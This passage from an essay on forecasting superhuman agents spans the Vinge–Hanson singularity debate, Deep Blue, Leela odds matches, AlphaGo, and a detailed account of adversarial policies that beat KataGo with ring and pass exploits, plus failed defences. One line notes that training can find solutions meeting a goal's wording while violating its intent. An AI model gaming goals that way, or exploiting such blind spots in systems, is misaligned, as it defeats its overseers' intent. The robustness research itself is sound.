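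The analogy is less comforting than it looks. A butterfly's caution works because natural selection had a very long time to fit it to large animals, and countless butterflies died along the way, whereas people would be meeting superhuman minds for the first time. The insects' models also fail badly when people do something new, such as spraying a field with insecticide. Finney did show that prediction can be useful even without any understanding, so the insect analogy doesn't prove that forecasting is hopeless.

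### What remained of the claim

By the end of the debate, Vinge was mainly defending the mild version of his claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and found little to object to in the new wording. He then became frustrated with how little it committed Vinge to. When Vinge wrote on 16 September that his idea did not restrict what the world after humans would be like, Hanson gave up on the focused discussion he had planned. As far as he could see, "singularity" now meant only that big changes would come when superhumans arrived.

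Vinge's answer to a related objection gives the mild claim somewhat more content. Michael Lorrey, another participant, argued that the singularity is only a horizon, which always stays ahead of people because their ability to imagine the future grows as they advance. Vinge replied that human minds had been flexible enough to cope with earlier technological horizons, but that the coming change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a person. This prediction would be false if people adapted to superhuman technology roughly as they adapted to electricity. But it rests on the same comparison between species that Hanson had challenged, so it did not resolve his disagreement with Vinge about goldfish.

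The debate offers some support for the view that people don't know which of their present models will survive. The posts by Finney and colleagues include a parody by Yudkowsky, in the style of the King James Bible, in which each debater sees the singularity in terms of his own profession. Vinge the mathematician finds it self-referential and therefore unknowable. Hanson the economist expects it to go at "a rapid but knowable pace", like other revolutions. Yudkowsky included himself, as a "cognitive engineer" who exalts intelligence above everything else.

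Defining a singularity by its unpredictability is also a problem because whether one happens then depends on who is asking and when. Bostrom (1997) made this point in *Re: Black Goo*, a post to an email list. If he found a way to make one meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, the singularity would not occur for him, even if computing power exploded and everything else changed at enormous speed. David Chalmers avoids the problem in *The Singularity: A Reply* by defining a singularity as a rapid rise to intelligence far beyond the human level, in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. Under this definition, a singularity that people predicted in some detail would still count.

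### Speed, and who is watching

How much the failure of present models matters depends partly on how quickly it happens. Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, in which superhuman intelligence arrives and transforms the world very fast, from a soft one. In a soft takeoff, people could replace each failed model with a better one in time to act on it, so they would need only short-range predictions. In a hard takeoff, they would have to rely on whatever they had worked out beforehand. Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff and said that, if one came, speculating about superhuman minds would be "a matter of life and death". But he thought a very hard takeoff was the most likely outcome, though he called it foolish to bet.

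The outcome Vinge rated second was that no singularity would happen, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of large software systems. He suggested an early sign of which outcome to expect. If engineers kept building large systems by designing every part, he would bet against a singularity. If they began to get the performance they wanted by unpredictable, more biological methods, the singularity was probably coming, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in terms of animals. Developers of today's most capable AI systems train large neural networks on data instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule, which is close to the sign Vinge described. This is evidence that a singularity may be coming, but it doesn't help predict what would follow.

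Vinge also considered how the change would look to people who became superhuman themselves through what he called Intelligence Amplification, in which computers help people become smarter. He agreed that they would see it more as a horizon than as a singularity, since each new stage would make sense once they reached it. But he doubted that they would still be the same people. A child grows from a four-cell embryo and includes everything the embryo was, he wrote, but it would be odd to describe the child as an embryo that has moved past a horizon. Someone deciding whether to become superhuman therefore gets little help from the fact that their later self would understand the result, because they have to decide with the mind they have now.

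## Deep Blue and later chess engines: a predictable result from unpredictable moves

Everyone defines the result of a chess game in the same way, an advantage Vinge's forecasters lacked. Chess also has a long record of games between people and programs. The most famous come from the two six-game matches between Kasparov and Deep Blue. Kasparov won the first 4–2 in February 1996 and lost the second 3½–2½ in May 1997.

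Deep Blue is the usual example of a program whose results people could foresee better than its moves, but before the 1997 match most experts got the result wrong. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a game-by-game account by the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat, they expected Kasparov to score at least four of the six points. They expected this because in the 1996 match Kasparov had lost the opening game, studied the program's play, and then won three of the other five games and drawn two. His rating had also since reached a career high of 2820.

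### What the programmers knew

The programmers knew far more about Deep Blue than the experts did. It examined about 200 million positions a second, twice as many as the year before, and IBM had hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to test it and improve its chess knowledge full-time. The team still could not tell from this that it would beat Kasparov. When it lost the first game, Benjamin was disappointed, because his tests had convinced him that it could play much better.

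In the second game, Deep Blue played a bishop move that Kasparov thought only the best players in the world could find. He could not understand how the same machine then overlooked a draw that he considered easy, and he suggested that people might have been choosing its moves. Schaeffer and Plaat attribute both the move and the oversight to how the program searched. It normally spent three minutes on a move but spent about 15 on this one, because the queen move it first preferred looked worse as the search went deeper. The queen move won material but gave Kasparov good play in return, while the bishop move kept the gains without that drawback. Deep Blue could search deep enough to see this, but the draw was slightly beyond its search depth.

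Knowing the method let the programmers anticipate what kind of mistake to expect, such as missing a line of play slightly too long for the search, but it did not let anyone predict the bishop move.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compares this kind of knowledge to that of a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict a single turn but confidently expects to arrive, and would expect the same if the friend lived in another part of town. That confidence depends on believing that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the streets. In 1997 the experts knew that Deep Blue aimed to win but misjudged how well it could play.

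### Why RandomBlue loses

RandomBlue picks each move at random, using the probabilities an onlooker assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The onlooker's forecast for any single move is therefore the same for both players. A worked example shows why the onlooker should still expect different results.

Suppose Deep Blue can sacrifice its queen, and the onlooker thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the sacrifice wins. Suppose also that Deep Blue will certainly play the sacrifice if it wins, and will play it by mistake one time in a thousand if it doesn't. The onlooker should then expect to see the sacrifice with probability 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1 per cent. If Deep Blue plays it, the onlooker should raise the chance that it wins to 0.02 ÷ 0.02098, or about 95 per cent. RandomBlue also sacrifices its queen 2.1 per cent of the time, but it chooses at random, whether or not the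 sacrifice works, so the chance that its sacrifice wins is still 2 per cent.

Small risks of this kind add up over a game. Suppose the onlooker's odds give a total of 3 per cent on each turn to moves that would lose. RandomBlue then has a 70 per cent chance of playing at least one of them in 40 turns. Deep Blue will avoid most of them because it can usually identify them. The onlooker gave them 3 per cent mainly because he couldn't tell which moves were bad.

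The onlooker's beliefs about Deep Blue actually contradict one another. By the ordinary rules of probability, the chance of a whole game is the chance of the first move, times the chance of the second move given the first, and so on:

P(m₁, m₂, …, mₙ) = P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁) × … × P(mₙ | m₁, …, mₙ₋₁)

In principle, the onlooker could use this formula to calculate the probability of every possible game, including the opponent's replies, and then add up the probabilities of the games Deep Blue wins. The total would be RandomBlue's chance of winning, because RandomBlue chooses its moves with those same probabilities. So the onlooker's odds on the moves imply that Deep Blue will probably lose, although the onlooker expects it to win.

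A logically omniscient onlooker would not face this contradiction. They would already have calculated what their odds on the moves implied about the result, and their forecast would agree, so they would expect RandomBlue to do exactly as well as Deep Blue. They would also learn nothing about the position from a surprising queen sacrifice, because they would already know whether it won. A real onlooker can't do this calculation because there are far too many possible games. Even if they could, they would need to know which moves were good before they could correct their odds. They can reasonably accept the contradiction and bet according to their forecast of the result, provided that the forecast has better evidence behind it than their guesses about moves.

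### Measuring strength by results

The best evidence for such a forecast is a record of earlier results. The Elo rating system, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo, turns this record into a number. If player A has rating R<sub>A</sub> and player B has rating R<sub>B</sub>, A's expected score is

E<sub>A</sub> = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. If A's rating is 800 points higher, the exponent is −2, and A's expected score is 1 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.99. Over 100 games, A should score about 99 points, though the formula doesn't predict how A will play.

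After each game, the Elo system adds K × (S − E) to the player's rating, where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K is a constant. If K is 10, a player who beats someone rated 800 points lower gains only 0.1 points, but would lose 9.9 points if they lost. Ratings therefore depend only on results against other rated players, and a player learns very little about their own strength by beating far weaker opponents.

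Engine ratings are hard to compare with human ratings. The rating formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone in a group would not change any forecast within it. Engines and people mostly play within their own group, and there are too few ordinary games between the two groups to align their scales. A report in the Vietnamese newspaper VnExpress, *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, gives a rating above 3600 for Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a leading open-source engine, and 2833 for Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player. If the two scales matched, Carlsen would score at most about one point in 84 games. He would certainly lose a match, but the figure of 84 is not reliable.

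Ordinary games could not quickly measure the rating gap either. In 100 games, the weaker player should score about one point if the gap is 800 points, and about a third of a point if it is 1,000. Telling these apart would take hundreds of games, and few grandmasters would want to play that many games they were almost certain to lose.

Even ratings based on human opponents depend heavily on the scale. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), by the developers of the engine Leela Chess Zero, describes a version that played fast games without its queen, while its opponents gave up only a knight. The same games gave it a rating of about 2582 on the blitz scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, and about 3036 on that of the website Chess.com. On a single scale, a gap that large would predict a 93 per cent score for the higher-rated player.

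### Agreeing with the engine

Another way to judge players is to count how often they choose the same move as an engine. Yudkowsky, with his modest knowledge of chess, could not tell strong players apart by comparing their moves with his own, and *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) offers evidence that even a strong engine has a similar problem. None of the many versions of Leela tested on positions from human games matched the human's move more than 46 per cent of the time. A version rated 2700 matched 40 per cent of the moves, whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

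If these ratings follow the Elo formula, the players rated 1900 would score about 99 per cent against those rated 1100, yet both groups agreed with the engine equally often. Grandmasters are much stronger than either group and presumably agree with engines more often, but the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring strength from the share of matching moves.

One reason is that some matches with an engine's moves mean much more than others. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess players' decisions, explains in *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* that matching an engine is far less significant when one move clearly stands out than when many are almost equally good. Even a beginner would recapture a queen, for example. In one case he examined, only six informative moves remained after he set the others aside. Four matched the engine and two were clear mistakes,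 a result he could not distinguish from chance. Stronger players also face stronger opponents, who may leave them fewer obvious moves, so their rate of agreement could stay low even though they are choosing better.

Regan's model estimates the chance of each move from the player's rating and the move's value compared with the alternatives. It can then predict how often a player of a given strength will agree with the engine. This helps to spot players who agree suspiciously often, but because the model needs the engine's evaluations, it does not help a person without an engine to foresee the engine's next move.

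### Games at material odds

Matches in which the engine starts without some of its pieces can avoid the problem of one-sided scores. If the handicap brings the engine's score close to 50%, each game gives much more information about the difference between the players. These matches also test how far better decisions can make up for fewer resources.

The ordinary version of Leela was not very good at odds games. In March 2024, playing without a knight, it lost 7–3 to the grandmaster David Navara in fast games. The developers then trained a neural network specially for these games, and VnExpress reports that the new version beat another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, by 9½–4½. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes an 18-game match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, who had 15 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move. Leela again started without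 a knight and won 14 games, drew two and lost two.

Human players did much better with more time. In January 2025, Joel Benjamin, who helped prepare Deep Blue in 1997, played a match against Leela in which the engine started each game without one of its knights. Benjamin had an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela replied at once. He was about 60 and rated 2473, well below his peak, but he won 4½–3½. According to VnExpress, he won the first two games by reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns, which engines have long handled badly. He accepted draws from better positions in later games, so he might have won by more.

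Starting without a rook is a bigger handicap than starting without a knight. In Jerusalem in November 2025, Leela played 31 games without a rook against people who had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. They ranged from good amateurs to a player rated 2463, and their average rating was 2166. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 18 wins for the engine, eight draws and five losses, or 22 points out of 31. By the Elo formula, a player expected to score that well would be rated about 155 points above the opponents' average, so the engine's performance rating was 2321.

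The same program, again without a rook, had achieved a performance rating of 2909 in blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, most of whom started with three minutes and gained two seconds per move. The difference of nearly 600 points measures how much the extra time helped people. The developers estimate that, in long games, a player rated about 2400 could score evenly against Leela at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 could do so at knight odds. The second estimate is based on very few games.

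Even the best players struggle in blitz. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest blitz players, lost 14–2 at knight odds and 9½–4½ at rook odds. He drew a match only when Leela started without a queen, in even faster games. Leela did eventually lose the 2026 challenge in which it gave up a queen for a knight. Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating was above 2700, beat it 20–14 despite a losing score on his first day. No other grandmaster came near an even score in the slower games, and the next best result was 25–32, by a player one title below grandmaster.

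Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who chooses the networks and settings for these programs, also reports the results, so the developers are describing their own work. But the games took place on a public website, and the human players competed for prizes in both the Jerusalem event and the queen-for-knight challenge. Xiong said his many earlier games against the version without a queen had helped him in the 2026 challenge, so results from a long series of games may reflect familiarity with the program as well as skill.

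Leela wins at these odds because people make mistakes. The Jerusalem report describes how Leela kept positions complicated until its opponents overlooked something, either because the position was too difficult or because they were short of time. The developers used Stockfish, another engine, to grade each player's accuracy. Nobody beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy score below 97 per cent, and some players lost with scores above 90. But an opponent who made no mistakes would almost certainly win every game with an extra rook, however strong the engine. Predicting the result of a game therefore requires knowing about the position and the opponent's weaknesses as well as the stronger player's skill.

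### A move with no reason behind it

Near the end of the first game in 1997, Deep Blue was losing. According to Murray Campbell, one of its designers, it had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible. At the last second it switched to a very bad move, and the team resigned. This was the program's 44th move, made with a rook (Ubergizmo, 2012). Campbell told Nate Silver, for *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), that a bug had made the program choose a move at random. The team fixed the bug before the second game (The Conversation, *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*).

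For one turn, then, Deep Blue did choose its move at random. Silver, quoted in Boyd (2015), argued that Kasparov could not find a purpose for the move and took it as a sign of "superior intelligence". If so, Kasparov inferred that a move he couldn't explain was probably better than it looked, which is the right inference about Deep Blue but the wrong one about RandomBlue.

An opponent who infers that a strong program's surprising move is good must allow for faults. Suppose a program has a 1 in 200 chance on each turn of choosing at random among 30 legal moves, and otherwise always plays the best one. The chance that a fault produces a particular silly-looking move is then 1 in 6,000. If the opponent had thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that this move was the best, seeing it played raises that to about 86 per cent. If the opponent had put the chance at 1 in 10,000, it rises only to about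 38 per cent, and a fault is the more likely explanation. A mildly surprising move from a strong program is therefore good evidence that the move is strong, but an absurd one may be evidence that the program is broken.

It is less clear that the bug affected the match. In the radio story *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014), Campbell said he had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night trying to work out the logic of the move. His theory was that Kasparov came to overestimate the program and so missed the draw in the second game, though he admitted he didn't know whether this was true. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard, speaking on his behalf, told Foo the idea was ridiculous and the move had no effect on Kasparov's later play. Schaeffer and Plaat describe Kasparov as exuberant after the first game, which fits the denial, but this was before any analysis that night.

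Greengard placed the shock in the second game instead. Kasparov had set a trap that computers usually fell into, and Deep Blue avoided it with a very strong move. After that, Kasparov no longer knew what kind of opponent he faced or whether it made mistakes. Later in the same game, Deep Blue made a mistake that would have let him draw by checking its king repeatedly. According to Greengard, Kasparov would have tried this against a person but assumed a computer would never allow it.

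Campbell and Greengard therefore disagree about where Kasparov's excessive respect for the machine came from, but both think it is why he missed the draw. He resigned without looking for it. Chess players on the internet soon found it, and his team waited until lunch the next day to tell him. He thought for five minutes before agreeing they were right, and later said he had never resigned a drawn position before.

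## Superhuman Go programs and the opponents that beat them

Kasparov gave Deep Blue too much credit in a single position. Later Go programs have earned far more credit than Deep Blue, yet some of them lose to an opponent that a novice can beat. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player captures the group by filling its last liberty.

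DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in a five-game match in Seoul in March 2016. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo combined search with two neural networks, a policy network that selects moves and a value network that predicts the winner. It first learned from thousands of games between experts, then improved by playing against versions of itself.

### Move 37

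On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth row from the edge. Envisioning's glossary entry *Move 37* reports that professional commentators at first assumed it was a mistake, because Go tradition strongly disfavoured placing a stone there at that stage. AlphaGo's policy network estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose it. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to an earlier version of AlphaGo, says on Google Arts & Culture that no experienced human player would ever have played it.

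The policy network had learned from human games, so its figure was an estimate of how likely a human was to play the move. If AlphaGo had sampled its moves from these probabilities, as RandomBlue does from an onlooker's, it would have played move 37 about once in 10,000 such positions. It chose the move because of its search. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons that the move must have had a very high estimated value to overcome its low probability. That estimate came partly from the value network and partly from simulated games played quickly to the end.

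The commentators couldn't see these estimates, so they had to judge for themselves whether the move was brilliant or a blunder. Its rarity was weak evidence for a blunder, since it showed only that people didn't play there. AlphaGo went on to win the game, but a win doesn't show that any particular move was good. Lee's opinion is better evidence. He had thought AlphaGo was just a machine that calculated probabilities, but the move changed his mind, and he said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

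*AI Finds A Way* (2026) credits discoveries like this to a training method that rewards whatever wins, even if no human has tried it. It warns that the same creativity can just as easily find solutions that satisfy a goal as stated but violate its intent.

Lee won the fourth game. Many professionals called his 78th move "divine", and a DeepMind team member later said the team had fixed the weakness it exposed. By the Elo formula, a 4–1 score corresponds to a gap of about 240 rating points, though five games are too few to measure it well. A later version of AlphaGo won 60 online games in a row against professionals. When Lee retired in 2019, he called AI "an entity that cannot be defeated".

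### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tried to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, much as AlphaGo had in its later training. The researchers measured its search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before a move, and estimated that it plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman above about 128 visits.

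Their attacker was a much smaller neural network that started with random weights. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could see that network's output for any position, but they didn't use its weights. A random player would have lost every game to the full KataGo, so the attacker first played early, weak versions and moved on to a stronger one each time it won often enough. It then played the strongest version with increasing amounts of search.

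The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. KataGo, playing without search, passed while it still had stray enemy stones in its territory, and under the rules it had trained on, that territory then didn't count. After its last move, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent and its winning margin at about 135 points. The attacker then passed, which ended the game, and KataGo lost by an average of 86 points. This attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games, and training it took 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

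Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The attacker lost every game against this patched version, so they trained a new one, which found a different attack. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. Training the new attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

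More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games with 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers also took the last position from which KataGo could have won in each of five games it had lost. Given a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

### The ring

The attacker first builds a small group that looks doomed and lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring of stones. The attacker then slowly encloses the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere, until the ring can no longer escape. In one analysed game, KataGo could have saved its ring as late as move 189 and won by a huge margin. The researchers think someone who had played for only a few months might have found the right move. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only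 one move before the capture.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests the cause may be that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone around the ring and can't tell when the information has come back to where it started. The network would then count the same liberties several times and judge the ring to be very safe.

The attacker is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points and then by 65.5, and over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server it ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the attacker, as in rock-paper-scissors. No single rating can describe these results, because a score of 97.3 per cent against KataGo would put the attacker more than 600 rating points above KataGo, while its other games put it far below.

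The attacker modelled KataGo as a player that doesn't search, so it didn't predict KataGo very accurately. But to set the trap, it needed to be right only about how KataGo would react to one kind of position, so the imitation argument doesn't rule out its success.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat virtually anyone. Other people have since beaten several other leading Go programs the same way.

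### Average and worst-case strength

Ratings and match records measure average-case strength, meaning how well a player does against the opponents it usually meets. Worst-case strength is how well it does against whichever possible opponent is hardest for it. If a program meets opponent *o* with probability p(o) and has an expected score of s(o) against it, then

average = Σ p(o) × s(o)

worst case = the smallest s(o)

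Suppose a program plays 1,000 opponents equally often. It wins 99.9 per cent of its games against 999 of them and 2.7 per cent against the other, which was KataGo's win rate against the attacker. Its average win rate is still 99.8 per cent, so the average does not reveal how badly it does in the worst case.

Self-play training did not make KataGo reliable in the worst case, although there was good reason to expect that it would. In idealised forms of self-play, the players converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's training opponent always tried to beat it, but that opponent was KataGo itself and had the same blind spot. A program that evaluates rings as safe will not try to capture one, so the training games seldom exposed the mistake. Rings are also rare in ordinary games, so a long record of wins against people contained very little evidence about them.

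*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes probabilistic robustness, which requires a system to perform well with high probability instead of in every case. It is meant to avoid both the brittleness of training for the average case and the excessive caution of training for the worst. The standard is sensible when difficult cases turn up by chance. By a loose analogy, KataGo would have met it before 2022 against ordinary opponents, almost none of whom would have stumbled on a winning ring, but not against the attacker, which produced rings on purpose.

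KataGo's record therefore justified confidence that it would beat opponents like those it had already faced, but not an opponent that was searching for a flaw. Kasparov had looked for weaknesses in Deep Blue during their 1996 match, but he had a few days and a handful of games, while KataGo's attacker trained on about a million. The general's staff would have the same difficulty with a record of victories in exercises, because an enemy who obtained a copy of the general's program could rehearse against it until something worked.

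### Three attempts at a defence

Wu began training KataGo against the ring attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker was losing to the new KataGo with search, in all 400 test games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of 400 games against the new KataGo at 4,096 visits.

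Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and added two new defences. The first was nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attacker, then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. The second was a different kind of neural network. KataGo and the other programs with this weakness probably all use convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbouring areas, so the researchers trained a new program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program reached roughly the level of the best human players and won two of three games against professionals.

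All three defences failed against newly trained attackers. The table gives an attacker's results against each program at the highest search setting tested, and the attacker's total training compute as a share of the program's.

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
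| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The top row lists 10 per cent for the attack that Wang and colleagues put at 14 per cent because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of the computing used to train KataGo. The 467 per cent is less reassuring than it looks because most of it is the computing used to train the original attacker. Adapting that attacker to the transformer program took less computing than training the program itself. The original attacker also won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer program at 512 visits without having trained against it. So convolutional networks are not the cause of the vulnerability, and Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining candidate. The transformer program became more vulnerable to the original attacker as its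 ordinary play improved.

The defences had some effect. Two attackers that had not taken part in the nine rounds won 81 and 91 per cent of their games at 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 per cent at 4,096. In normal play, the defended KataGo was only about 107 rating points weaker than before.

Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if its games contain no point where an all-knowing observer could hand the decision to a person of ordinary skill who would reliably and deliberately do much better. None of the defended programs met this standard. An amateur can defend against all of these attacks almost every time. Someone who has learned to defend against one ring attack can almost certainly defend against the others, but KataGo seems to need to learn each variation separately.

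### How narrow the flaw is

A defender of KataGo can reply that all this concerns one odd shape. KataGo had been public for about three years before the attack and had many professional and enthusiast users, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. The team itself learned of it only after their program had found it. A forecast in 2021 that KataGo would beat any human challenger would have been right. The attack also fails on small boards, where the ring does not fit, and KataGo remains far stronger than any person at ordinary Go.

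This is a fair defence of the old forecast, but it holds only if nobody searches for weaknesses. One team had to search only once, and after that Pelrine could win by hand. The flaw is also less isolated than it first seemed. Besides the ring and the early pass, Tseng and colleagues found a "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones while expecting to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, which lets the attacker rescue a group that had looked lost. The attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

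However, most of the attacks that still worked against deep search were rings, which gives some hope that training could eventually remove the weakness. Defending against known attacks takes much less computation than finding new ones. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), while finding new attacks took 5,114. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to generate attacks with less computation, so that a program can train against many more of them before an opponent finds one.

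## What chess and Go experts have learned from stronger programs

Pelrine learned to beat KataGo by studying another program that could already beat it. Most experts study strong programs to improve their ordinary play, and as they improve they should also get better at predicting the programs' moves. A stronger player's moves might therefore be unpredictable only until people have had time to study them. This is consistent with the imitation argument, since a person who learned to predict every move would no longer be the weaker player.

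### Perfect play from a table

An endgame tablebase is the strongest possible player to study. It lists every position that can arise with a few particular pieces, with the result of each under perfect play. *How God plays chess* (Friedel, 2018) describes how Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories built one of the first, for king and queen against king and rook. Thompson's program generated all 1.9 million positions and worked backwards from checkmate.

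White is the side with the queen. The program first assigned 0 to every position in which Black is checkmated. It then took back one move from each of these to find the positions where White can mate at once, and marked them 1. Next it looked for positions with Black to move in which every legal move leads to a position already marked, and marked them 2. It repeated these steps until it could mark nothing more.

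The number is how many moves, counting both sides, the game will last if both play perfectly. If Black's only legal moves lead to positions marked 5, 9 and 13, Black's position gets a 14, and the best defence is the move to the position marked 13. If White can choose between positions marked 8 and 12, White's position gets a 9. The highest number in Thompson's table was 61, so the longest win takes White 31 moves. The program left about a tenth of the positions unmarked because White cannot win them, for example when Black can take the queen immediately.

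An endgame table lists how many moves White needs to win from each position that White can win. A program plays perfectly by looking up the positions it can reach and choosing the lowest number for White or the highest for Black. Anyone who knows the rules can check an entry against the entries one move later. But the table gives no reason for a move except its number, so a master who asks why the rook belongs on a strange square learns only that any other move loses sooner.

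Top players told Thompson and Friedel that winning with the queen was easy, and then failed against the table's defence. One of them was Walter Browne, who won the United States championship several times. *Mark Rubery Chess*, a newspaper column, dates his attempt to 1978, though Friedel remembers Thompson's work as coming a few years later. Browne played Thompson's chess machine Belle from one of the two positions where winning takes the full 31 moves. That left him 19 to spare under the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. According to *Browne v Belle*, a Chess.com post by DavidMMIX, he conceded the draw after 45 moves.

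Rubery explains that the ending looks easier than it is because, in tournaments, the player with the rook usually doesn't know how to make the win difficult. Masters had therefore judged the ending from games against poor defence, from which they could learn little about perfect defence.

Browne prepared for a rematch and won the rook on move 50, the last one allowed. DavidMMIX points out that Browne's final 16 moves repeat one technique, which leaves Black with only moves that worsen its position. Peter Leko, later a leading grandmaster, also failed against the computer at first, as a 14-year-old guest at Friedel's house. He worked out a method in bed that night and won without a mistake the next morning. Neither had to foresee each of the rook's moves, because each had a method that worked against every defence.

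Some wins in larger endings seem to offer no such method. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* describes an eight-piece position in which White needs 273 moves to reach a clearly won position. In this clear case of Vingean uncertainty, someone with the table can be certain of the result and how long it will take, and can confirm each move as it comes, but has little hope of guessing the next one.

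Perfect play can also be of limited use to a chess player. Thompson told Friedel that when a position was drawn, his program didn't play for a win and would sometimes give up its queen for a rook, because the game was still a draw. A person playing a fallible opponent would keep the queen and hope for a mistake. The table's moves were perfect for the goal Thompson had given the program, but a chess player's goal is slightly different.

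Thompson thought that storing a table for all 32 pieces would require dismantling a planetary system. For the full game, experts have to learn from strong but imperfect programs whose choices come from a neural network instead of a list of numbers.

### Looking for new ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in its network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for concepts that people don't have, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

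When AlphaZero examines a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as another list of the same length, v. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives v · z, which measures how strongly the concept is present. To find a concept, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and judged worse. They looked for a v such that

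v · z⁺<sub>t</sub> ≥ v · z⁻<sub>t</sub> at every step t

where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a worse one. Many lists satisfy this, so they chose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs, which tends to set most of them to zero. For ideas that a plan avoids, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They searched in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, because ideas that AlphaZero learned late seemed the most likely to be new to people.

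This produced many candidates, and some were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues first kept only the concepts they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, which ruled out 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then checked the rest for novelty by trying to rebuild each concept's list from patterns in the network's response to human games, and then from patterns in its response to AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1 per cent of those left, so fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates remained.

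The novelty test compares games, so it shows that an idea is rare in the games people have played. People may still know the idea but seldom get to use it.

### Four grandmasters

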